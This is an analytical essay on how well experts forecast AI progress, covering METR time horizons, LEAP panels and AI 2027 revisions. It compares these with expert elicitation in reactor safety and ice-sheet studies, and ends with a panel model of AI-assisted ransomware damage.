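*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, which surveys experts and the public every month. Its second round, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In that round, experts put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematics problems, at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and its AI agents had found the solution. One such event doesn't by itself show that the experts were badly calibrated. Some of the low forecasts may also have reflected the prize rules more than expectations about AI's ability. Several panelists pointed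 out that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible.

Experts appeared to miss by more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% is about two problems, so the forecast was off by about three, even though it seems about five years behind. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though no single model had solved more than one.

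The panel has also forecast METR's time horizons, this time at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

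The horizon had already passed the public's median forecast. It needed to grow by only 10% to pass the experts' median and 13% to pass the superforecasters', with more than seven months left. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would pass both in about two months.

The panel's longer-range forecast is harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. Cotra puts the long-run rate for 50% horizons at a little under two doublings a year. If 80% horizons grow equally fast, they would reach eight hours by late 2027. For the experts' date to be right, growth would have to slow to roughly a third of that rate. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a risk assessor who uses their median is also assuming one.

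### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The direction of the error depends partly on who is forecasting. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people, most with some experience in AI, answered a survey about AI in 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than the tournament's superforecasters.

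Participants could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, so this survey is the most useful one for the second check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the share of intervals that contained the outcome. The last column below is calculated from those shares.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it | Intervals that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
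| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% | 20 of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% | 19 of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% | 39 of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% | 18 of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% | 31 of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% | 47 of 111 |
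| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% | 30 of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. Including the last two questions lowers the figure to about 77%, so this group was not badly overconfident overall.

Epoch AI didn't separate outcomes above the upper bound from outcomes below the lower one, but the direction of most misses can be guessed from the medians. On Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, the outcome was well above the median, so most of those 104 misses were probably on the high side. The 49 misses on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern were probably on the low side. The other 51 could have been on either side. For the benchmarks alone, that makes about 57 probable misses on the high side and 19 on the low side, but the difference depends on only three benchmarks. If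 Cybench scores had risen a little more slowly, most of it would have disappeared.

The forecasting error on Cybench, a hacking test, was partly about how companies would behave. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. A forecaster who reasons this way may predict a low score without believing that the model is weak.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. Respondents gave 60% and 65% chances of smaller increases for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both happened. These results are harder to interpret than test scores, because a company's rating depends on its caution as well as its model.

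AI hacking ability has since improved even faster. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. Whether this lead counts as a miss under the second check depends on how far models normally stray from the trend, and so on how wide an interval a forecaster should have drawn around it.

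Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published an interval for 2026. In January she forecast a year-end 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40, by her later account. The upper bound is 1.7 times the median and the median is 1.6 times the lower bound, so the interval is nearly symmetric in ratio terms. By early March she thought the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, the reported horizon for METR's newer scorable tasks was about 40 hours, which is at her original 80th percentile. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, and even a well-calibrated 80th percentile should turn out too low one time in five. Her January interval may have been better than she came to think.

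She also forecast whether AI would manage ten particular tasks by the end of the year, and scored the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. Of the easier five, AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and probably a third, a simple story game. Of the harder five, it still could not organise a wedding, but it had arguably managed one, research worthy of a top mathematics journal. People disagreed about whether it could write the paper as well as find the proof.

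If the forecasts are well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be completed by December. The August count is consistent with that, although Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

### How much AI speeds up research

Some of the clearest surprises in the other direction concern AI's usefulness in real work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without AI tools. Experts had predicted that the tools would speed the developers up, but the tools slowed them down. This result belongs in the upside tail because AI that slows skilled programmers down is further from automating AI research than the experts believed.

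The finding may already be out of date. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR later judged its newer developer study too confounded to measure the speed-up reliably. METR still took the participants' behaviour and interviews as signs that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before.

Test scores are still an unreliable guide to how well models do useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The best model averaged roughly 82% against that standard. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this result, so it can't count as a failed forecast.

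The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has recorded errors in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. In the scenario, for example, AI scores 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. The summary figure also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February.

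The group then moved its date forecasts earlier three times. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029.

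Three forecast revisions in the same direction can be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Forecasters who have already taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

Their main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and looked at a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August,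 the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the forecasting group's most aggressive model.

The 1.7 is an estimate with two tails rather than a measured outcome, so this is not a clear miss beyond an upper bound. On the first check, METR's interval extends further upward, by a factor of about 1.5 compared with 1.3 downward. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which also extends further upward, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be less than a tenth, and the August forecast would not have missed. METR also judged that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this, so readers can't check one of the steps in attributing the faster scores to an AI-driven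 speed-up.

### Problems with adding up the misses

People are more likely to write about a forecast that failed badly than about one that was roughly right. The 2025 survey is valuable partly because Epoch AI reported every question in it, including the unremarkable ones. Elsewhere, published examples of AI beating expectations are a selected sample.

Another bias arises because forecasts that prove too late can be scored sooner than forecasts that prove too early. Suppose two experts each predict that AI will reach some ability in 2030, one about virology and one about robotics. If AI reaches the first in 2025, that forecast can be scored as too late right away. If AI won't reach the second until 2040, nobody can score that forecast as too early until 2030 has passed. A tally made before then counts only the early arrivals. The same bias affects questions about the best score so far, because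 a new record can exceed the forecast in January, but nobody can tell that the record fell short until December. This is why forecasts about the virology test, the programming benchmark and the May time horizon could all be scored early. Forecasts with a fixed closing date, such as those in the 2025 survey, avoid the problem once that date has passed, and the misses in that survey were much more balanced.

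Some events also appear in more than one tally. The slow progress on SWE-Bench Verified counts against both the 2025 survey and *AI 2027*, and advances in mathematics are counted in the tournament, the panel and Cotra's list. The 906 intervals in the survey come from many people forecasting the same seven outcomes.

If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the domain experts' about 1 in 500. If one cause drove all four, so that the least expected result never happened without the others, the chances would be 2.3% (about 1 in 43) and 8.6% (about 1 in 12). The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the same few companies' language models improved at all these tasks over the same three years. If so, the forecasters made one large error about how fast language models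 would improve, and an evaluator learning from it should extend the upper tail of her next capability forecast once, not once for each benchmark where the error appeared.

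## How nuclear safety and sea-level research elicited extreme outcomes

One hidden cause can drive several surprises at once, and forecasters in other fields struggled with this before forecasters of AI progress did. Nuclear engineers and glaciologists also have to estimate the probability of extreme outcomes without waiting to see how often they occur. They developed structured *expert elicitation*, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, and Touzet and colleagues recommend that AI risk modellers adopt it.

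### A reactor study with narrow error bars

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the risk from commercial reactors, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The country had about 50 plants, and no accident had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so his team could not estimate the risk by counting past disasters. Instead, they broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve. They estimated the probability of each failure, using data where they had it and judgement elsewhere, and then combined the probabilities.

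The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, estimated a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. The table with that figure gives no range, but notes under the charts give an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way for the probability of an accident and 4 either way for the number of deaths.

Those ranges pass the first check because they extend by the same factor in both directions. Two other ranges in the same notes extend further toward less harm. For property damage from reactor accidents, the team allowed a factor of 5 downward and 2 upward. For the probability of the largest recorded disasters of other kinds, it allowed a factor of 20 downward and 5 upward. The second range may be reasonable, because an extreme event that has happened once may be much rarer than that one occurrence suggests, but the team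 did not explain either range in the notes.

In 1977 the commission set up a seven-member review group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the error bounds were too narrow but could not say by how much.

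The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team may have underestimated the risk by mishandling common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems that engineers had treated as independent. It may also have overestimated the risk, because it gave no credit for operators who improvise in an emergency and because regulators' habitual caution influenced its choice of uncertain inputs. WASH-1400 was supposed to be realistic, and the reviewers expected regulators to add their usual safety margins afterwards. Since the estimate already included some of that margin, caution would be applied twice.

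The reviewers did not take a position on the central estimate, but wider error bars would have raised the expected number of accidents, as a wider interval raised the mean task length in the earlier example. If the distribution is lognormal, widening its 90% interval from a factor of 5 to a factor of 20 on either side of the same median more than triples the expected accident rate.

Others thought the study too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. It agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. An Electric Power Research Institute report cited in the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) conceded that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear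 group, the commission withdrew its support for the study's estimate of overall risk, announcing that it did not regard the estimate as reliable.

### From rough factors to whole distributions

The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, came out in 1990 and covered five plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the study's elicitation procedure as a response to the Lewis review and to later comments on a draft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission convened seven panels of 3 to 10 experts from industry, universities, the commission and its contractors. Decision analysts warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on questions with known answers. The experts then reviewed and discussed the evidence and gave probability distributions for the quantities that mattered most and had the least data.

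The analysts repeatedly drew values from all these distributions and recalculated the risk each time. WASH-1400's summary had applied the same few approximate factors to all reactor accidents, but NUREG-1150 could give a separate distribution for each result. It usually summarised each distribution by its mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The commission warned that any one of these figures could mislead, because a few high values can dominate the mean of a very broad distribution.

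The new intervals still omitted uncertainty about how radiation spreads and harms people, because the analysts had no time to include it. The commission also advised caution about any estimated risk at or below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, since events that nobody had analysed could matter more at that level. Readers could at least see what the error bars did not cover, which they could not do from WASH-1400's summary.

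### How high the ice sheets could push the sea

Glaciologists faced a similar shortage of data. Satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about two decades, and computer models simulated sudden ice loss poorly. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 experts to estimate how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought 22 experts to two workshops in 2018. In both studies, the experts estimated a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity.

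| Ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | 2012 survey, about +3.5 °C | 2018 workshops, +2 °C | 2018 workshops, +5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 10 cm | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| Median | 29 cm | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| 95th percentile | 84 cm | 81 cm | 178 cm |
| Distance from median to 95th | 55 cm | 55 cm | 127 cm |
| Distance from 5th to median | 19 cm | 23 cm | 44 cm |

The two sea-level intervals should be compared in centimetres, not ratios, because extra snowfall on Antarctica could outweigh melting and make the contribution negative. In centimetres, the upper side of each interval is between two and three times as long as the lower. On a ratio scale, the 2012 interval is even, with a factor of 2.9 on each side, and the +5 °C interval is longer on the low side, with a factor of 7.3 below and 3.5 above. Ratios suit METR's time horizons better, because those cannot fall below zero.

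The experts had a physical reason for the long upper tail. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, and if a warmer ocean destroys the shelves, ice resting on land below sea level could flow out much faster. Greenland's surface melting responds more steadily to temperature. In the +5 °C scenario, Greenland supplies about half of the average contribution, but in the highest tenth of outcomes Antarctica supplies about 70%. East Antarctica's contribution has a 5th percentile of −11 cm, a median of 2 cm and a 95th percentile of 46 cm.

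The upper tail also depends on whether the ice sheets reach extremes together. The chance that all three exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked experts how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. For +5 °C in 2300, they give a 95th percentile of 8.2 metres if the ice sheets are independent and 9.7 metres with the links the experts described. Adding the three separate 95th percentiles would give 12.1 metres. This is the same problem as common-cause failure in reactors, and a standard Gaussian model misses it because it treats the most extreme events as independent even when ordinary ones are linked.

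When experts give only three percentiles, the analyst must choose how to turn them into a full distribution. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found that this choice considerably affected Antarctic projections, especially in the tails.

The upper tail grew as research continued. Between the 2010 and 2012 surveys, the experts' upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution in 2100 rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while their central value hardly moved. By 2018 the range was wider, even for a smaller temperature rise. The experts had reason for this asymmetry, because they had learned of more ways ice could disappear quickly, but nobody will be able to score their forecasts until 2100.

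### The high end in a separate box

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, instead gave a "likely range" in its 2013 report, running from roughly the 17th to the 83rd percentile. Under high emissions, that range was 6 to 35 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100. Bamber and colleagues objected that it ends just below the values that matter for risk management. In their own results for 5 °C of warming, East Antarctica's contribution is four times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 83rd.

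The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report kept a main range for sea-level rise but added a separate high-end case. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the main range as 0.55 to 0.90 metres of total rise by 2100, under one fairly high emissions scenario and based on processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. The high-end case assumes still higher emissions and includes ice processes in which the IPCC has low confidence. Its 83rd percentile is 1.61 metres by the same date.

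This shows readers the extreme case without letting a speculative mechanism widen the main range. It is less helpful to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, because the rule for acting on a small probability requires a probability, and a percentile from a model that scientists have little confidence in can't simply be used as one.

### The case that scientists avoid drama

Some researchers think the IPCC's reticence is part of a wider habit. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to effects of warming that assessments had under-predicted. They suggested that norms such as restraint and moderation make scientists more afraid of sounding alarmist than of understating the danger. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both that paper and the 2019 ice-sheet study.

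A sceptic can reply that the cases are selected. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged some over-predictions but thought they were less common than under-predictions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued as usual. The actual rate was closer to 0.2 °C, partly because greenhouse gases increased less than the scenario assumed. A fair test would need every forecast from a given set of reports, as with the second check.

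A panel may also leave a process out of its published range even though its members think it could happen. They may privately expect a long tail but publish a short one because they cannot agree on a number. A different format could fix that one-sided reporting, whereas a biased belief would persist in a confidential elicitation. The evidence from elicitation is mixed. Bamber and Aspinall's experts gave a larger ice-sheet contribution than the IPCC's 2007 report had, but their estimate implied a total sea-level rise about 35% below what a model based on past temperatures and sea levels predicted for a similar scenario.

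I find the argument plausible for sea level but much weaker as a general rule about experts. It would be a mistake to raise every AI estimate because of it.

### Cooke's way of weighting experts

The ice-sheet studies combined experts' judgments using the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s to give more weight to people who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty.

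1. **Ask seed questions.** The experts give a 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for quantities from their field whose true values the organisers can find out. The 2018 workshops used 16.
2. **Score calibration.** The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *s* is the share that actually fell in a bin, *p* the share that should have, and *n* the number of questions, the analyst calculates 2*n* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*). The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by luck (from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom).
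3. **Score information.** Narrower distributions score higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 30 and 40 score about 1.16, while 10, 50 and 90 score about 0.04.
4. **Set the weights.** The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 100%.

This calculation uses three of the real experts as if they were the whole panel. The calibration and information scores come from Bamber and colleagues, and I back-calculated the number of misses from the calibration scores.

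| | Expert 3 | Expert 14 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% interval | 1 of 16 | 4 of 16 | about 12 of 16 |
| Calibration score | 0.517 | 0.399 | 0.00000001 |
| Information score | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.53 | below the cut-off |
| Weight | 48% | 52% | 0% |

Expert 2 gave the narrowest distributions and gets zero weight. Suppose the three experts put the chance of some extreme outcome at 2%, 10% and 40%. The weighted average is about 6%, while the plain average is 17%. The choice of weights mattered much less in the actual study. Among the eight experts who passed the cut-off, equal weights gave a 95th percentile of 179 cm for +5 °C in 2100, and performance weights gave 170 cm, both before an adjustment for ice loss already under way.

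Expert 14 got the largest weight despite missing four of the 16 true values. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss that many or more only about 7% of the time. The calibration score is less strict because it also counts how answers fall around the median, and because its chi-square formula is only approximate with so few questions. A high weight is therefore weak evidence that an expert has placed the tails correctly.

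### How often experts miss

Most experts do worse. Only two of the eight European experts in the 2018 study passed the lenient 1% cut-off, a proportion that Bamber and colleagues describe as in line with most such studies. *A Study of Expert Overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 intervals with a stated confidence of 90%, taken from studies that used Cooke's method, and found overconfidence that varied across studies and experts. Without training or weighting, the errors can be very large. In *Managing Overconfidence* (1992), Russo and Schoemaker tested professionals in several industries, and roughly half of the true values fell outside their 90% intervals.

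These results justify wider intervals, but they don't show which side to widen. Calibration scores don't show this either, because an expert with three misses above the upper bound and one below the lower bound gets the same score as an expert with one above and three below.

Weighting experts by performance seems to help. Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights have outperformed equal weights in tests that score experts on some seed questions and check the panel on others. Cooke co-wrote the study, so he is not a neutral judge of his own method, but the test is reasonable.

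### What AI assessors can't borrow

AI assessors have few good seed questions. The 2025 AI forecasting survey had seven questions with known outcomes. If an expert's upper bounds are too low 15% of the time instead of 5%, there is still a 32% chance that none of the outcomes of seven independent questions will exceed them. Most available questions also concern test scores or company revenue, but risk assessors must estimate the probability of harm. The virology forecasts suggest that skill at predicting test scores or revenue may not carry over to predicting harm.

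AI systems also change faster than ice sheets. Glaciologists were assessing the same ice sheets in 2018 as in 2012, though they had learned more about them, whereas an AI panel may be judging a model that its developer replaces within months. AI risk modellers also face this problem when they use the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again.

Many AI forecasts resolve within a year, so a standing panel could collect dozens of seed questions, whereas ice-sheet forecasts for 2100 take decades to resolve. But Cooke's calibration score treats the questions as independent. If twenty questions all depend on how fast language models improve, someone who guessed that one trend correctly will look well calibrated on all twenty, and may be badly wrong when the trend changes.

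## A panel estimate of AI's effect on cyberattacks

Good seed questions are scarce for AI, but a panel can give structured estimates without them. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would help ransomware gangs, which break into a company's computers, steal and encrypt its data, and demand payment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the results as part of a set of nine risk models, each covering one type of attack. Human experts supplied the estimates for one model, in which gangs of about ten people attack small businesses. The estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts.

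### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for gangs that get no real help from AI. For the small-business model, they assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year.

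The 6.4% is itself the product of the estimates for each step of an attack, because a gang has to complete every step. The steps include getting into the network, running its own software there, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines and encrypting the data. Each estimate assumes that the gang completed the step before.

To account for AI, the modellers used two benchmarks, Cybench (the hacking test from the 2025 forecasting survey) and BountyBench (which uses real security flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them). They gave the experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. The expert imagined an AI system that could reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, then estimated, for example, how many gangs would attack small businesses if they had that system. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates.

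Some of these questions are hard to answer sensibly. The modellers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt data, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. An expert who sees no connection might leave the original figure unchanged or give a very wide range.

The questions also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage and leave out part of the upside tail. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which removes part of the downside tail. The experts' ranges can't correct for either omission, because the questions they answered already contained these assumptions.

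### Two rounds of estimates

The procedure derives from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately in writing, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, a variant whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts make both sets of estimates privately, and the discussion in between doesn't have to end in agreement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the four questions that the experts answer about each quantity:

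1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value?

The aim is to reduce overconfidence, and letting experts choose their own confidence level probably suits people who don't think in percentiles. But if an expert is 80% confident in a range of 50 to 400, the answers don't show how much of the remaining 20% lies above 400.

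SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. People who already thought AI was important for hacking may have been more willing to take part, which would have pushed the estimates up, but there is no direct evidence of this. Superforecasters led the discussion between the rounds.

Each of the nine experts supplied a ninth of the combined distribution, whereas Cooke's model would have weighted them by how well they answered test questions. With equal weights in a panel this small, one expert can supply the whole downside tail. If one expert's estimates are far above everybody else's, the panel's 95th percentile is only that expert's 55th percentile, because the top 45% of that expert's distribution makes up the top 5% of the panel's.

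### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most a quarter, so two experts who both expect a large effect must give similar answers. Even if AI made every step certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise only about 16-fold, from 6.4% to 100%. Any greater increase in damage has to come from more gangs, more attempts or costlier attacks, which are the factors the experts disagreed about most.

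Some of the disagreement was about whether particular obstacles would stop attackers. Several experts argued that new gangs are kept out by the usual need to join an established ransomware operation, rather than by a lack of technical skill. One such operation, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. The experts were also split over ransoms. A small company can pay only a limited amount, but a gang that threatened to harm a healthcare provider's patients might be able to demand far more. When experts are divided in this way, averaging their estimates can produce a figure that none of them considers likely.

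Murray and colleagues also tested whether the experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Disagreeing with eight well-informed colleagues is usually a reason for doubt. The correlation between range width and distance from the average had a mean of 0.38 across the experts, but it varied from 0.08, or almost no relationship, to 0.8.

This doesn't test calibration, because the whole group could be wrong, and an expert who knows something the others don't is right to give an unusual estimate confidently. Some of the correlation may also come from the units. The modellers measured both width and distance by subtraction, so an estimate in hundreds of thousands of dollars will tend to have a larger width and distance than a probability. If they combined all 50 estimates without rescaling them, even a careless expert's estimates would show some correlation.

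At least two sets of answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for gangs with AI was a third of the figure for gangs without it. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability.

### How the fitting shapes the tails

Four answers don't specify a full distribution, so the modellers fit one to them. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. When the best guess is high, most of the range lies below it, so the longer tail is usually the upside one, in which AI helps the gang less than expected.

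For quantities they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest possible value *b*. Its mean is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 50, a most likely value of 100 and a highest value of 400 has a mean of about 142, well above the most likely value.

The bounds *a* and *b* equal the expert's lowest and highest plausible values only if the expert is 100% confident in the range. If the expert is 90% confident and the modellers put 5% of the probability on each side of the range, the fitted distribution runs from about 29 to about 708, with a mean of about 190. That mean is a third higher than it would be at 100% confidence, even though the expert's other three answers are the same.

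The distribution assigns zero probability to values outside its bounds, whatever they are. A lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles, 50 and 400, has nearly the same most likely value (95) and a slightly lower mean (173), but it assigns about a 0.1% probability to values above 1,000. Bounding the range can therefore remove extreme values without lowering the mean.

A 0.1% chance of a very high value hardly matters for the number of gangs, but it could matter a great deal for the damage per attack. If one successful attack in a thousand spread beyond its target and caused $800 million of damage, the average damage per attack would double, from $0.8 million to $1.6 million. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that their approach probably underestimates total risk when a factor has such a tail, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. This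 is a weakness of the published figures, and it affects only the downside tail.

### Uncertainty about the total

To estimate total damage, the modellers pick one expert at random, draw a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiply the values. They repeat this many times. Taking all the values in each round from the same expert preserves any tendency of that expert to give high or low answers across factors.

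The calculation largely treats the main factors as independent, which they probably aren't. If attacks succeed more often, more gangs will want to try. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The worst combination has a 25% chance if the two are independent and a 50% chance if they always rise and fall together, which also makes the expected number of successful attacks a quarter higher. Leaving out this link shortens the downside tail. On the other hand, the models also leave out the extra money businesses would presumably spend on defence if their losses rose sharply.

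In nearly all of the nine models, the spread of total damage grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The tails of the human experts' distribution also became heavier relative to its middle. Murray and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the experts had some evidence about existing AI but had to imagine a system that solved every task in both benchmarks.

The human panel's mean for total damage, which the study's main charts show, was above the 75th percentile. The experts' own distribution therefore gives a more than 75% chance that expected damage is below the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is this high only if the 90% interval extends by a factor of more than nine on each side of the median. The mean is the right figure for weighing costs, but a reader who takes it for a typical estimate will think the panel was more pessimistic than it was. Part of the increase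 from one level of AI to the next may also come from wider ranges rather than higher best guesses, as would be expected from the third check.

The total is an estimate of *average* yearly damage, and the damage in a single year could be much higher or lower. Its 95th percentile therefore reflects uncertainty about the average, not the damage to expect in the worst year out of twenty.

The simulated experts' estimates for the same small-business model show how the factors combine. These are for AI that solves all the benchmark tasks:

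| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ most likely | Most likely ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 77% | 92% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
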